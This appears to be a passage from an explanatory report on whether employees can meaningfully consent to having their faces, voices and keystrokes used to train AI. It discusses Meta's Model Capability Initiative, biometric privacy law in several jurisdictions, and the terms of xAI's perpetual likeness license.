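A manager can also use goodwill as an inducement by hinting that volunteers will be considered first for promotion. And if Maya signs away the rights to her face for only her normal wage, the company has profited from her anxiety, whether or not it meant to cause any. The arrangement can then fairly be called exploitative, even if it isn't coercive.

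### Signing for a bonus

A bonus that Maya can decline without penalty doesn't coerce her. It may still be an undue inducement, but ethicists disagree about what that means. On one view, large sums cloud people's judgment and lead them to discount risks. *The ethical permissibility of financial incentives* favors a second view, that an incentive is undue when people who don't want to take part find it irresistible. On this view, the bonus could be undue even if Maya's judgment is clear. She may know exactly why she dislikes the license and still sign because the bonus would cover two months of rent.

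*Compensation for cures* is skeptical of this worry, arguing that if participants understand the risks, an ethics committee is unlikely to know better than they do whether the money is worth it. This argument is persuasive for a medical trial whose risks doctors can describe, but less so for an AI persona that the company hasn't designed yet, because nobody can yet tell workers what the risks are.

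The opposite complaint is that the bonus is too small. *Exploitation* (Wertheimer, 1996) focuses mainly on deals that both sides agree to and benefit from, but that are still unfair because one side takes too much of the gain. Wertheimer defines a fair price as roughly what informed people would pay in a competitive market. If the company pays Maya $500 for a license that would cost it $5,000 from an actor, she is better off and may be glad of the money, but the company has still underpaid her.

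Philosophers find it hard to explain what is wrong with this offer. The company could have offered Maya nothing without wronging anyone, and she prefers $500 to nothing, so it is unclear how the offer wrongs her. *Exploitation's Grounding Problem* argues that consent is morally valid in many standard cases of exploitation, and that if valid consent makes a deal permissible, many of these deals are not wrong. Even if such a deal is wrong, the underpaid worker may have consented to it. Her complaint is then about the price, and more money would resolve it, but more money would not resolve the complaint of a worker who signed to keep her job.

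### The case for accepting the signature

Adults often accept unpleasant duties at work, such as travelling away from their families, cleaning up after strangers or wearing costumes they find ridiculous. Hardly anyone thinks their consent is invalid because they needed the wages. Need alone can't invalidate consent. A patient who will die without surgery has no acceptable alternative but can still validly agree to it, because the surgeon did not cause the illness and isn't threatening to make it worse.

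Selling one's likeness is not unusual. Actors and models do it for a living, and many ordinary employees appear in their company's advertisements. Some would enjoy being the face of an AI product and want to be paid for it. If courts treated every employee's consent as invalid, a cautious company would stop asking its staff and hire outside performers. Employees would lose that income, which would most hurt those with the fewest other ways to earn it. Justifying this as being for their own good would be paternalistic.

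This argument is strongest for someone who learns about the recording before taking the job. An applicant who reads about it in the job advertisement can decline before giving up anything for the job.

### Why a recording is unlike other duties

An employee who first hears about the recording after starting work is in a weaker position than the actor, who decides beforehand. The employee may have left another job, moved to a new city or turned down other offers because of terms that the company now wants to change. Frankfurt's merchant doesn't have this power over customers, who can usually buy their groceries elsewhere the same day.

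Employees who quit can also lose more than their pay. Many Americans get health insurance through their employer. A foreign worker on an H-1B visa, which depends on a sponsoring employer, generally has up to 60 days after losing the job to find another sponsor, change status or leave the country. Even a well-paid, highly educated worker in this position may have less power to refuse than a contributor who can delete an app.

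The duration of the license is the strongest reason to treat recordings differently. Workers who quit stop traveling, cleaning or wearing the costume when their wages stop, but a perpetual license continues. Leaving, the usual option for an unhappy employee, doesn't recover the recording. At xAI's advertised rates, a tutor earned between $17.50 and $32.50 for half an hour of filming that the company may use forever.

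A ban isn't necessary, because a company can let staff refuse and give them other work at the same pay. This gives staff another option, which avoids the objection that it is paternalistic. If the company offers no alternative, requires existing staff to provide their faces and voices, and keeps the license after they leave, their signatures are poor evidence that they agreed freely.

### Studies of workers' power to refuse

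Researchers have little evidence on whether workers feel able to say no. Chowdhary and colleagues (2023), in *Can Workers Meaningfully Consent to Workplace Wellbeing Technologies?*, examined tools that use sensors and activity data to monitor employees' wellbeing. They asked 15 participants, across six focus groups, to discuss a hypothetical case. They took their standard for consent from a model used in sexual health education, under which consent should be freely given, reversible, informed, enthusiastic and specific.

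"Can Workers Meaningfully Consent to Workplace Wellbeing Technologies?" concludes that power relations at work limit people's ability to withhold consent, leaving workers open to "meaningless" consent. Participants wanted changes to company policy as well as to the technology, so a better consent form would not have satisfied them. The study was small, and no participant had to refuse a real request. But wellbeing tools at least promise workers some benefit, unlike a license to use their faces in a commercial product.

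Kyi, Mahuli and colleagues (2025), in *Governance of Generative AI in Creative Work*, interviewed 20 visual artists and designers, writers and programmers about AI companies' use of their work. They asked about consent, credit and compensation, which campaigners often present together as the remedy for unwanted training. They found that the role of all three in protecting workers was less straightforward than the public debate suggests, and that there was a gap between the protections interviewees wanted and what governments, companies, publishers and platforms provide.

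The interviews were about drawings, prose and code, so they are only indirectly relevant to faces and voices. Kyi and colleagues also cite a study of software engineers by Widder and colleagues that bears more directly on whether workers can refuse. In that study, even engineers with more power than their colleagues felt that they lacked control over their own work and could not resolve their ethical concerns. Well-paid technical staff may therefore not be able to simply object.

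Samples of 15 and 20 can show why people feel unable to refuse, but not how common the problem is. Neither study tracked what happened to workers who turned down a real request. A company could produce better evidence quite cheaply by comparing how many employees agree when managers can see their answers and when managers can't.

### Meta's Model Capability Initiative

Meta gave its American employees no choice in April 2026, when it announced that software on their work computers would record mouse movements, clicks and keystrokes and take occasional screenshots. Khaleej Times' *Meta to start capturing employee mouse movements, keystrokes for AI training data* (2026) describes the internal memos, which Reuters had seen. Meta wanted to train AI agents to use computers as people do, because its models still struggled with things like dropdown menus and keyboard shortcuts. Employees could help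 "simply by doing their daily work".

Meta called the program the Model Capability Initiative, or MCI. A spokesperson said the company would use the data only to train models, never to assess employees' performance, and had safeguards for sensitive content. He did not say which content the software would leave out.

Employees objected at once, and Platformer's *The week that Meta employees became training data* quotes chief technology officer Andrew Bosworth's replies. He suggested that staff worried about the tracking of Gmail not check personal email on a work computer. When someone asked about opting out, he answered, "No there is no opt out on your work provided laptop". He also said that the project had completed a privacy review. *Petition Against Meta's Model Capability Initiative*, which employees wrote later, says that nobody provided a completed review when staff asked about them.

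Meta did not install the software on its European employees' computers, which Platformer attributes to European privacy law and worker protections. Meta could evidently run the program without this large group, which suggests that it did not need every employee's data.

In the same week, Meta confirmed that it would lay off about 8,000 people, a tenth of its workforce, starting on May 20, and leave 6,000 open positions unfilled. Bosworth had told staff that the company was working toward agents that "primarily do the work" while people direct and review them. An employee who disliked MCI therefore had to choose between protesting, at the risk of being picked for the layoffs, and helping to train software that might later do their job. Meta may not have intended the layoffs as a threat, but they made refusal more frightening.

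Some employees protested anyway. On May 12 they posted flyers in at least five American offices (Bansal, *Tech Workers Are Fighting Against Silicon Valley's AI Push*, 2026). The flyers called the tracking software an "Employee Data Extraction Factory" (The Next Web, *Meta employees protest new mouse-tracking software days before mass layoffs*, 2026).

By June, reports also indicated that MCI might be collecting much more than Meta had first described. TechSpot, citing internal documents reviewed by Reuters, reports that the software covered more than 200 apps and websites. Meta acknowledged in an internal FAQ that the software could capture emails and chats between American employees and colleagues abroad. According to some employees' analyses, it also collected code changes, browsing history, clipboard actions and the times when a computer went to sleep. A Meta spokesperson called the employees'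 claims "fundamentally inaccurate" but did not address the technical details.

That month, Meta made its first concession by letting employees pause the tracking for up to 30 minutes at a time and request a full exemption. The Next Web's *Meta will let employees stop being tracked* notes that the company's memo did not detail the criteria for approval. DIGIT mentions practical grounds, namely bandwidth or charging problems for remote workers and the handling of sensitive material. It is unclear whether Meta would have exempted someone who simply did not want to train its models.

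Soon afterwards, on June 22, Meta paused the program for another reason. One of its engineers had discovered that people across the company could open data collected through MCI, reportedly including private conversations, performance data and transcriptions. Meta said it was investigating and had no indication that any employee had improperly accessed the data, according to The Next Web's *Meta pauses its employee mouse-tracking program over data-security fears* (2026). Employees who had accepted Meta's assurances about safeguards had relied on a system that failed within about two months.

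MCI was still suspended in mid-September, when Business Standard published the latest available account, *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired* (2026). Meta has indicated that participation would be optional if the program returned. It has not explained how it used the data it had already collected, or said whether it trained any models on that data.

By then, more than 1,800 employees had signed the petition, a little over 2% of a workforce of roughly 80,000 before the layoffs. The others were not necessarily willing, since people had good reason to keep their names off a list that spring. GMX (2026) reports that one worker told the BBC many employees supported better AI at Meta but objected to how the company had introduced the tracking.

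Meta has a reasonable argument for compulsion, since volunteers may differ from everyone else and an opt-in program could give a model a skewed picture of how people work. TechTarget's *Meta's AI training with keystrokes* raises this drawback. But Meta had already accepted a skewed sample by leaving out Europe, and its later willingness to make MCI optional suggests that it could manage without compulsion. In June it also backed down after reassigning thousands of engineers to AI training roles, a move that employees called "the draft". It told them that it would "defer to each individual's choice", according to The State of AI's *Meta Drafted Thousands of Engineers Into AI Training* (2026).

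### How behavioral data differs from a face or voice

An employer has a better claim to record keystrokes than faces. It owns the laptop and pays for the work done on it, and most office workers expect some monitoring of both, but it does not own their faces. The argument that adults accept ordinary job duties is therefore stronger for MCI than for a filmed conversation, at least while the software records only how people use menus.

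Workers have less control over what continuous tracking records than over what they reveal on camera. A person being filmed knows when the camera is on and can choose not to mention a divorce, but someone who spends all day on a tracked computer will sooner or later type a password or open a message from a doctor. Meta's employees worried about immigration documents and credit card details. Pausing the tracking for half an hour helps only those who remember to do so before opening or typing something private.

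The data also includes people who never had the chance to agree. When an American employee chats with a colleague in Dublin, the software can capture both sides of the conversation, and a release signed by the American cannot give consent for the colleague. In a filmed session, both participants at least know they are being recorded.

The rhythm of someone's typing, including hesitations and corrections, can help a security system identify them. Keystrokes are still more anonymous than a face in some ways, because people are unlikely to recognize a friend in an AI agent that fills in spreadsheets, and the agent won't embarrass the worker by flirting with strangers. The main danger for the worker is that the agent learns the job. One Meta employee described the aim as "an AI that knows which dropdown to click", along with what to select and what to do next. Those choices require professional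 judgment, which takes people years to acquire and which employers pay them for.

Refusing keystroke tracking also protects a worker less than refusing to be filmed. A worker who declines to be filmed keeps their own face and voice out of the company's files, whatever their colleagues decide, but an employee who opts out of tracking may still lose the job to an agent trained on their colleagues' keystrokes. Protesters at Meta demanded that the company scrap MCI entirely, and an individual right to opt out would not have been enough for those who feared replacement.

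## What privacy law requires before an employer records faces and voices

Laws differ on whether an employer may make consent to biometric collection a condition of the job. The same signed consent can satisfy the law in Illinois and have almost no legal force in France.

| Where | May the employer make consent a condition of the job? | Who can enforce the rule? |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois | Yes, after written notice | Workers and other individuals |
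| Colorado | Only for four purposes, unless the job itself makes the collection expected | State officials |
| Texas | Yes, and most AI training no longer needs consent | The attorney general |
| California | The main privacy law generally requires notice, not consent | State officials, and workers after some data breaches |
| European Union | Almost never | Regulators and workers |
| China | No, but the employer may not need consent if it can show necessity | Regulators and workers |

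The laws in Illinois, Colorado and Texas mainly cover measurements taken from a recording, so an employer that only stores a video may owe the worker nothing under them. Its duties begin when software turns the face or voice into numbers, which normally happens when a company trains a persona.

### Voiceprints and face scans in Illinois

The Illinois General Assembly's *Biometric Information Privacy Act* (BIPA, 2008) is the American law workers are most likely to hear about, because it lets individuals sue. It was written with finger scanners in mind, and its opening findings list their use in grocery stores, gas stations and school cafeterias.

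BIPA defines a biometric identifier as a retina or iris scan, a fingerprint, a voiceprint, or a scan of hand or face geometry. It also covers "biometric information", meaning any information based on an identifier and used to identify someone. It excludes photographs and physical descriptions such as height and eye color.

Photographs are exempt, but federal judges have generally held that software makes a scan of face geometry, which is not exempt, when it measures a face in a photograph. Cesar Padilla's suit over the selfies he uploaded to Grok depends on this distinction. A judge would presumably treat a video as a series of photographs, so an employer could store a video without a release but would need one before measuring the face in it.

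BIPA does not define "voiceprint", but *Delgado v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2024), a case in the US District Court for the Northern District of California, has done much to clarify the term. Natalie Delgado, an Illinois resident, sued Meta after dictating messages and making calls through Messenger. Meta replied that it had only recorded her voice and had never used the recordings to identify her. Judge Susan Illston let the main claim proceed, reading "voiceprint" as data that could identify a person, whether or not anyone used it for that.

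At that stage Illston had to assume that Delgado's factual claims were true. In June 2026, with evidence before her, she again refused to end the case in Meta's favor, though Delgado has yet to prove her case. Law360's *Meta Fails To Knock Out BIPA Voiceprint Privacy Claims* reports that the parties still disputed whether Meta had obtained the recordings in a way that could identify Delgado. The evidence included systems that could link recordings to user accounts, according to the law firm Barnes & Thornburg's advice to employers, *The Voiceprint You Didn't Mean to Create*. Meta also argued that nobody has a voiceprint until they formally enroll by submitting a voice sample under their name. Illston rejected that argument but declined to say when a recording becomes a voiceprint.

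On Illston's reading, a speaker embedding is probably a voiceprint, because software can use it to recognize a speaker. An employer would also struggle to argue that it couldn't identify the speaker, since the employer knows whom it filmed. But that knowledge is only limited support for calling the embedding a voiceprint, because if a name on the file were enough, every labeled recording would be one.

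Face data is harder to classify. In *Zellmer v. Meta* (2024), a federal appeals court ruled that face measurements fall outside BIPA if they can't identify anyone. A persona developer could argue that its data records only facial movements, not identity. The experiments by Chapariniya, Vuillecard and colleagues weaken that argument, because their model often identified people from expression and jaw movement alone. But BIPA's term "scan of face geometry" is an awkward fit for a list of smiles and raised eyebrows, and no court is known to have applied the term to that kind of data.

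### Signing to keep an Illinois job

Before collecting an identifier, a company must tell the person in writing that it is doing so, for what specific purpose, and for how long. It must also receive a written release, which the Illinois General Assembly defined to include "a release executed by an employee as a condition of employment".

Under BIPA, an employee's signature counts even if an Illinois employer required it as a condition of employment. This doesn't give employers a new power to dismiss people, but most already have that power, so the natural reading is that they may tell staff to sign or leave. The rule makes more sense for a fingerprint time clock, which an employer can hardly run if half the staff refuse to use it, than for an AI companion, but the definition doesn't distinguish between them. BIPA therefore controls what an employer must disclose without limiting how hard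 it may press for a signature.

An employer can still get the release wrong. A release that mentions only "commercial products" arguably states no specific purpose, and it is doubtful that "perpetual" counts as a length of time. A release also comes too late if the software has already extracted a voiceprint.

Contractors and app contributors may not count as employees, but they can give informed written consent or an electronic signature. BIPA accepts an electronic symbol or process that someone adopts with the intent to sign, so a tap on "I agree" could be enough if the app first properly explains the purpose and duration.

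### Testing a perpetual, sublicensable release

A valid release permits collection, but BIPA still limits what the company may do afterwards. Two of these limits conflict with the kind of license xAI obtained.

The first is the destruction deadline. A company must publish and follow a policy for permanently destroying identifiers once it has satisfied its initial purpose for collecting them or three years after the person's last interaction with it, whichever is earlier. BIPA makes no exception for people who agreed to a longer period. Suppose a tutor whom xAI laid off had no contact with the company after November 30, 2025. If BIPA applied, xAI would have to destroy that tutor's voiceprint by the end of November 2028, despite its perpetual license.

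A company's license to the footage could last longer than its right to keep the embeddings extracted from it. The company could delete the embeddings on time, keep the video and extract new embeddings in 2035. The worker could argue that this was a new collection and needed a new release, while the company would argue that the old release covered it. The company's position would be weak if the old release had set no definite period.

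The other limit is that no company may "sell, lease, trade, or otherwise profit from" a person's biometric identifier. Here too, BIPA has no exception for consent, although the next clause allows a company to disclose an identifier if the person consents. An Illinois worker can therefore consent to a company sharing their voiceprint, but not to the company selling it.

Whether a sublicense breaks the rule depends on what it transfers. If speaker embeddings count as voiceprints, a company that sells them to another developer is selling identifiers. If it sells only the video, it may not be selling an identifier. The buyer would still need to give notice and obtain a release before extracting a voiceprint, and a form that doesn't name the buyer may not be enough.

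The law is least certain in the most common case, selling the finished persona. Courts have not read "otherwise profit" to cover everything that makes money. Biometric Update's *BIPA Section 15(c) claims* quotes a court that rejected a ban on "any use of biometric data that brings a benefit" because it would lead to absurd results. The court looked for a transaction in which the company gives someone access to biometric data in return for something of value. The data can itself be sold, or it can be so integrated into a product that using the product gives customers access to it.

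The US District Court for the Northern District of California used this test in 2024 when it dismissed Delgado's profit claim but allowed Delgado to amend it. Delgado had essentially alleged that Meta used voice data to improve its services, and the court held that this was too remote from a sale. A worker whose half hour of recordings helped train a large speech model would probably face the same objection. The claim would be stronger if the company sold a character that ran on the worker's own embedding, because each customer would be paying to use that embedding.

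A successful plaintiff can recover $1,000 for a negligent violation and $5,000 for a reckless or intentional one, or actual damages if higher. Since 2024, repeated collection from the same person by the same method has counted as one violation, so an employer doesn't owe a separate sum for each day of filming. According to Amundsen Davis' *Seventh Circuit Ruling Curbs BIPA Damages for Illinois Businesses*, a federal appeals court decided on April 1, 2026, that this limit also covers older cases. Unlawful collection from 200 workers could still cost an employer between $200,000 and $1 million. A large AI company can easily afford that, but it can also avoid the risk by not hiring in Illinois. BIPA exempts most banks, so most Illinois banks could film their tellers for a virtual assistant without following these rules.

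### Colorado's ban and its exception for job descriptions

Colorado comes closest to giving employees a right to refuse. The Colorado General Assembly's *House Bill 24-1130* (2024), in force since July 1, 2025, lets an employer require biometric consent for only four purposes:

- controlling access to secure places, equipment and software
- recording when the working day and longer breaks start and end
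- workplace safety or security
- public safety in an emergency

An employer must ask for consent for any purpose not on the list, including training an AI persona. It may not make consent a condition of employment or retaliate against someone who refuses.

The law also covers more of what a persona developer collects. Its definition of a biometric identifier includes "behavioral patterns or characteristics" if they are unique to a person and software can use them to identify that person. A characteristic way of smiling fits this better than "face geometry". Its definition of "employee" includes contractors and interns, and the employment law firm Littler concludes that the consent requirement applies to almost the whole workforce.

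But another clause could undo much of this for data workers. It exempts collection for uses that match an employee's reasonable expectations, based on their "job description or role". National Law Review's *Beyond Fingerprints* interprets this as removing the need for consent, but warns that employers who rely on it take a considerable legal risk.

An employer could rely on an advertisement like xAI's, which calls recording "a fundamental part of the role". Someone who took the job after reading that could hardly claim to be surprised at being recorded, unlike an accountant whose employer suddenly wanted footage for an avatar.

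The worker's best reply is that the exception concerns how recordings are used as well as whether they are made. A tutor may expect to record speech to improve how Grok processes it, without expecting to help animate a sexual companion. If courts accept that argument, an employer would have to describe the product in the job advertisement as well as the task. Otherwise, employers could avoid most of the ban by adding a sentence to every job description.

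Colorado also forbids companies to sell, lease or trade biometric identifiers, and it requires them to delete the identifiers within 24 months of the last interaction with the person, or sooner if the purpose for collecting them ends. But these provisions protect a "consumer", and the state's wider privacy act defines that term to exclude people acting in an employment context. Employees may therefore have the right to refuse but no protection against the sale of their identifiers. The law also allows a company to buy a biometric identifier only if it pays the person and obtains consent, and only if the purchase is unrelated to any product or service it provides to them. This rule fits apps that pay for recordings, but it too applies only if the contributor counts as a consumer.

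Workers can't sue under the act; the attorney general and district attorneys enforce it. The tutors of Project Skippy made their recordings about three months before the act took effect, but the act also applies to companies that keep or use older identifiers after that date.

### Texas exempts AI training

Texas used to offer workers modest protection. The Texas Legislature's *Business and Commerce Code* requires a company to inform people and get their consent before capturing a biometric identifier for a commercial purpose. The consent need not be in writing, and an employer may require workers to give it. The attorney general can seek up to $25,000 for each violation. Meta paid Texas $1.4 billion in 2024 to settle claims under this law, according to Loevy & Loevy's *Marin v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2026), a complaint in one of the voice-training suits.

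The law is stricter than BIPA on disclosure in one way, because a person's consent allows a company to pass on their identifier only to identify them if they disappear or die. An ordinary sublicense would not meet that condition. The company must also destroy the identifier within a year after its purpose expires.

Since January 1, 2026, however, none of this has applied to developing, training or offering AI models, unless someone uses or deploys the system to identify a specific individual. Texas defines an AI system as any machine-based system that infers from its inputs how to generate outputs, which covers every persona discussed so far. The law therefore no longer requires a Texas employer to ask for workers' consent before extracting their voiceprints to train a character.

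If a company captures an identifier for training and later uses it for another commercial purpose, the storage, sale and destruction rules apply again. For example, they would apply to a voiceprint first used to train a companion and then used to verify callers. They probably would not apply to cloning a worker's voice for a new character, because the clone imitates the worker without trying to identify them. The exemption would then leave workers without these protections when a persona copies their voice, which is when they most need them.

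### California employees get notice

The California Consumer Privacy Act (CCPA) has fully covered employees, job applicants and contractors who live in California since January 2023, if the business is large enough. Its definition of biometric information includes face images and voice recordings from which software can extract an identifying template, and also typing rhythms, provided the business uses or intends to use the information to establish someone's identity.

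But the CCPA generally lets a business collect this information without consent. The business must tell workers what it is collecting, why and for how long, and must use the information only in ways that are reasonably necessary and proportionate to the purpose. If an employer requires filming, workers aren't given a chance to refuse. Workers can ask to see, correct or delete their data, although a deletion request doesn't necessarily reach a trained model. They can also limit some uses of biometric information, but this right mainly covers uses meant to identify them, and an avatar developer can say it isn't identifying anyone.

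The CCPA forbids retaliation against employees who exercise these rights, but they don't include a right to refuse to be filmed. Individuals can sue under it only over a security breach, as the US District Court for the Northern District of California noted in the Delgado case. A Californian could therefore have a CCPA claim over the breach at Mercor, a company that recruits data workers, but not over an unwanted recording.

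### Why European regulators distrust an employee's consent

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to ordinary video and audio of an identifiable person as well as to voiceprints. A company needs a legal basis for everything it does with the data, and consent is one of the six it can use. Article 4 defines consent as freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous.

Article 7 adds two conditions that are hard to reconcile with a perpetual release. People may withdraw consent at any time, as easily as they gave it, though withdrawal does not make the company's earlier use of the data unlawful. Courts judging whether consent was free must also pay close attention to whether a contract was conditional on consent to data use that the contract did not need. Recital 43, an explanatory passage in the regulation, rules out consent as a basis where there is a clear imbalance between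 the parties. It also presumes that consent is not free when people can't consent to different uses separately. A single signature covering facial recognition, avatar training and voice cloning could be challenged on that ground.

The European Data Protection Board, which represents the national regulators, applied these rules to employment in its 2020 guidelines on consent. The Board considers it unlikely that employees can refuse without fearing some harm, and concludes that consent should not be the basis for most data processing at work.

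The board allows exceptions, and its example involves filming. An employer asks people who sit near a film crew in the office whether they mind appearing in the background. Anyone who objects gets an equivalent desk elsewhere until the filming ends. The workers' consent can be valid because they can refuse without being penalized. Being recorded for an AI persona involves much more than appearing in the background for a few minutes, but an employer could use the same arrangement.

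In 2019 the Greek data protection authority fined a local PwC company €150,000, partly because it had led employees to believe that it was processing their data with their consent when it was relying on other grounds. An employer that collects releases as a precaution while relying on other grounds may therefore make its position worse.

An employer has two realistic alternatives. One is to claim that the recording is necessary to perform the employment contract. This is plausible for an actor hired to perform for an avatar, but not for an engineer hired to write code. Adding a recording clause to the engineer's contract does not by itself make the recording necessary.

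The employer can also claim a legitimate interest, but it then has to show that its purpose is lawful, that it needs this data for that purpose, and that the workers' interests don't outweigh its own. Workers can object. Using hired performers or volunteers would often be less intrusive, so the employer would need a good reason to make its whole staff take part.

Article 9 sets a stricter test for biometric data, but only when the company processes it "for the purpose of uniquely identifying" someone. This depends on why the company uses the data, whereas the test in the Delgado ruling is whether the data could identify a person. A developer that wants only to animate a character may therefore avoid the stricter test, though it still needs one of the ordinary legal bases. Article 9 could still apply for another reason, because it also covers data about health, political opinions and sex life,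 and a tutor who follows xAI's suggested topics might discuss any of these.

The EU's Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to its technology laws, has not made employee consent easier to obtain. The part already in force changes the AI Act but not the GDPR's definition of consent. In November 2025, the European Commission published a separate proposal that would state that companies may rely on legitimate interests to develop AI, and would give people an unconditional right to object. It would also allow some leftover sensitive data in training sets. In practice, workers would be able to object instead of being asked for permission, but objecting to an employer is difficult for some of the same reasons as refusing consent.

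### China's necessity test

China's Personal Information Protection Law (2021) lets an employer process staff data without consent when this is necessary for managing personnel under lawfully adopted workplace rules or a collective contract. Processing biometric data also requires a specific purpose and sufficient necessity. A face scan at the door of a secure laboratory might meet these requirements. Training a character for sale to the public is hard to describe as managing personnel, so the employer would normally need separate consent, which the worker must give voluntarily and can withdraw. The necessity test is useful because it makes the employer explain why it needs this person's face, which Illinois law does not require.

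### The claim that training extracts voiceprints

None of the Illinois protections apply unless training creates a biometric identifier. In May 2026 a group of journalists, podcasters and audiobook narrators asked the federal court in Chicago to decide whether it does. Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia Sued by Journalists, Podcasters Over AI Biometric Claims* (2026) reports that they accuse Nvidia of taking voiceprints from publicly available recordings. Similar suits name Adobe, Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, ElevenLabs, Meta, Microsoft and Samsung. Capitol News Illinois quotes their lawyer, Ross Kimbarovsky, as saying the companies built a billion-dollar industry on "stolen voices".

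Meta's Voicebox model can imitate a voice from a two-second sample. The complaint by Loevy & Loevy against Meta argues that this is possible only if the model learned in training to represent what distinguishes one speaker from another. The complaint calls these representations voiceprints, regardless of the term engineers use, and alleges that the model's parameters now encode the plaintiffs' voiceprints.

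The last step is the weakest, because such a model can also imitate people it never trained on. Its ability to clone someone therefore doesn't show that it trained on that person or stores a record of them. The plaintiffs would have an easier case if they could show that Meta's software computed an embedding for each speaker during training. BIPA's consent rule applies to collection, so computing those embeddings without consent could violate it even if the finished model kept no trace of the speakers.

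The plaintiffs also have to show that the companies used their recordings. Apple's lawyers say the plaintiffs "allege only that their recordings are available on the internet", according to The American Bazaar's *Apple, Meta, and 7 tech giants face lawsuit over AI voice* (2026). In late August the nine suits were before seven judges, and Apple had asked for a single judge to hear them all. Google and Meta had already asked for dismissal, according to MediaPost's *Google, Meta Seek Dismissal Of Voice Actors' Suits* (2026). No decision on the suits' central theory has been reported.

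Meanwhile, plaintiffs are using the theory against more companies. *Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act Litigation v. AI companies* (2026), a chart from May, also lists suits against music generators and against Fireflies.AI, which transcribes meetings.

Unlike these plaintiffs, workers who signed a release can easily prove that the company recorded them, but they must show why the release doesn't defeat their claim. Part of the complaint may help them. The plaintiffs argue that Meta's terms of service can't serve as a release, because users accepted them after Meta had collected the data and because phrases like "training models" are too general. A tutor who signed in advance can't use the first argument but could still use the second.

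If the plaintiffs win, companies will need releases from everyone whose voice they train on, and will probably hire more people who are willing to sign. If the plaintiffs lose because the court finds that training doesn't create voiceprints, BIPA's destruction deadline and ban on sales won't protect workers who signed releases either, at least for data used only in training.

### Meta's September 2026 victory in California

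Nicholas Robinson, a Californian, made much the same complaint about Messenger as Delgado but sued under an anti-hacking law. Judge Charles Breyer dismissed the case on September 15, 2026, because Robinson had consented by accepting Meta's terms of service, according to MediaPost's *Meta Defeats Privacy Suit Over 'Voiceprints'* (2026). Law360's *Meta Beats Proposed Privacy Class Action Over 'Voiceprints'* reports that he had agreed to the use of his data when he opened his account. A separate BIPA case against Meta continues, according to Kimery's *Meta defeats California voiceprint suit as judge finds data use authorized* (2026).

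The two results are compatible because the claims have different requirements. An anti-hacking claim fails if the person authorized the access, and general terms can be enough to show authorization, while BIPA requires written notice of a specific purpose and period. Robinson's defeat is unfavorable for a Californian worker who signed a broad release and later brings a claim that depends on lack of permission, because a signed form is usually better evidence of permission than a website's terms. The defeat doesn't establish that the same form would satisfy BIPA.

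Companies can't easily escape BIPA by writing another state's law into the contract. Illston refused to apply the California law named in Meta's terms to Delgado's claims because doing so would have defeated a fundamental policy of Illinois. Bloomberg Law's *Facebook Messenger Biometric Privacy Suit Will Stay in Illinois* (2026) reports that a federal judge in Illinois, Nancy Rosenstengel, reached the same conclusion in another Messenger case on February 20, 2026. Both rulings concerned users, but an Illinois employee could make the same argument against a release that names California law. However, many employment contracts also require private arbitration, so a court might never hear that argument.

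## What a perpetual license gives away

The license affects whether a worker has a complaint at all, while clauses on governing law and arbitration affect where the worker can bring it. Gizmodo quotes xAI's license as perpetual, worldwide, non-exclusive, sub-licensable and royalty-free. Each term gives the company something different, though lawyers often copy such strings from one contract to the next and most people who sign them skip over the words. A worker with any bargaining power could accept some of the terms and refuse the rest.

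### The five terms in xAI's license

If a contract doesn't say how long it lasts, courts are often reluctant to treat it as permanent and may let either party end it after reasonable notice. The word "perpetual" makes it much harder for the worker to end the contract this way. It also lets the company wait for better technology. Footage that could only train a cartoon's expressions in 2025 might be enough to create a lifelike double in 2035, and the company could rely on the same signature unless a law or another part of the form prevented it.

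The word "worldwide" matters most to people who sell their likeness for a living. Actors in advertisements often charge by territory, so a brand that has paid to show an actor in Canada must pay again to show the same advertisement in Germany. A worldwide license gives away all of those later sales. The privacy laws of the countries where the company operates still apply, but a tutor in Ohio whose voice turns up in a product sold only in Brazil may not find out, and probably can't afford to sue there.

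Of the five terms, only "non-exclusive" protects the worker, but the worker still can no longer promise anyone exclusivity. Suppose a bank wants to hire a former tutor as the only face of its virtual assistant. The tutor would have to disclose that another company already holds a permanent license to that face, and the bank might well choose someone else. An actor could lose a good deal this way, though most tutors lose nothing.

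The word "sub-licensable" in xAI's form removes a protection that American law may otherwise provide. The widow of bandleader Glenn Miller had licensed a company to run an orchestra using his name and likeness, and the company let other orchestras use them too. In *Miller v. Glenn Miller Productions* (2006), a federal appeals court held that the company needed express permission to do this, because people who license their identity have an interest in choosing who uses it. (Miller's adopted children still lost most of the benefit of the ruling because they sued too late.) xAI's form obtained that permission from the tutors in advance, for companies they could not name.

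A sublicense may also weaken xAI's promise not to create a "digital version" of the tutor. A company normally can't pass on more permission than it has, so if the promise limits the license, it limits every sublicense too. But a court could read the promise as a separate undertaking by xAI, which the sublicensee never made. The tutor might then have a claim against xAI for breaking the promise, but none against the company that made the double. A release could avoid this problem by requiring every sublicensee to accept the same limits.

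A worker who grants a "royalty-free" license may still have received a generous fee at the start, as actors sometimes do when a client buys all future rights in one payment. The tutors received their ordinary hourly wage.

### Terms common on data marketplaces

The quoted phrase doesn't contain "irrevocable" or "transferable", although either could appear elsewhere in the form. Both words are common in the terms of apps and websites that buy recordings from the public. Neon, which pays people for recordings of their phone calls, used both when it became popular in September 2025. Its license was also exclusive and covered derivative works.

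A perpetual license is not necessarily irrevocable, so a worker might still be able to end one if the company seriously broke the agreement. In *Nano-Proprietary v. Canon* (2008), a federal appeals court held that a patent owner could not terminate a license that was both perpetual and irrevocable, even for a material breach, and could only claim compensation. If xAI's form doesn't make the license irrevocable, a tutor whose digital double appeared in a product could try to end the whole license over a serious breach, which would be worth far more to the tutor than damages for one broken promise.

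A transferable license lets the holder hand the entire contract to another company and end its own involvement. The worker may then have to deal with a business they have never heard of. With a sublicense, the original holder usually stays involved, so the worker can still complain to the company that signed the agreement.

How much a contributor gives up under an exclusive license depends on what it covers. If it covers only certain recordings, the contributor can't sell those again but can make new ones. If it covers the contributor's voice, they may be unable to work for anyone else. Few people who upload twenty minutes of speech would knowingly license their voice this way, and a court would probably want very clear wording before enforcing such a license.

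"Derivative works" is a copyright term for new works based on an existing one, such as a translation of a novel. Permission to create them clearly lets a company edit or dub a recording. It is less clear whether the company can also make the speaker say new things, because copyright protects the recording and not the sound of someone's voice. A contributor could argue that they licensed changes to a file but not the use of their likeness. The company would answer that a clone made from the file is a derivative work, so the contributor agreed to it.

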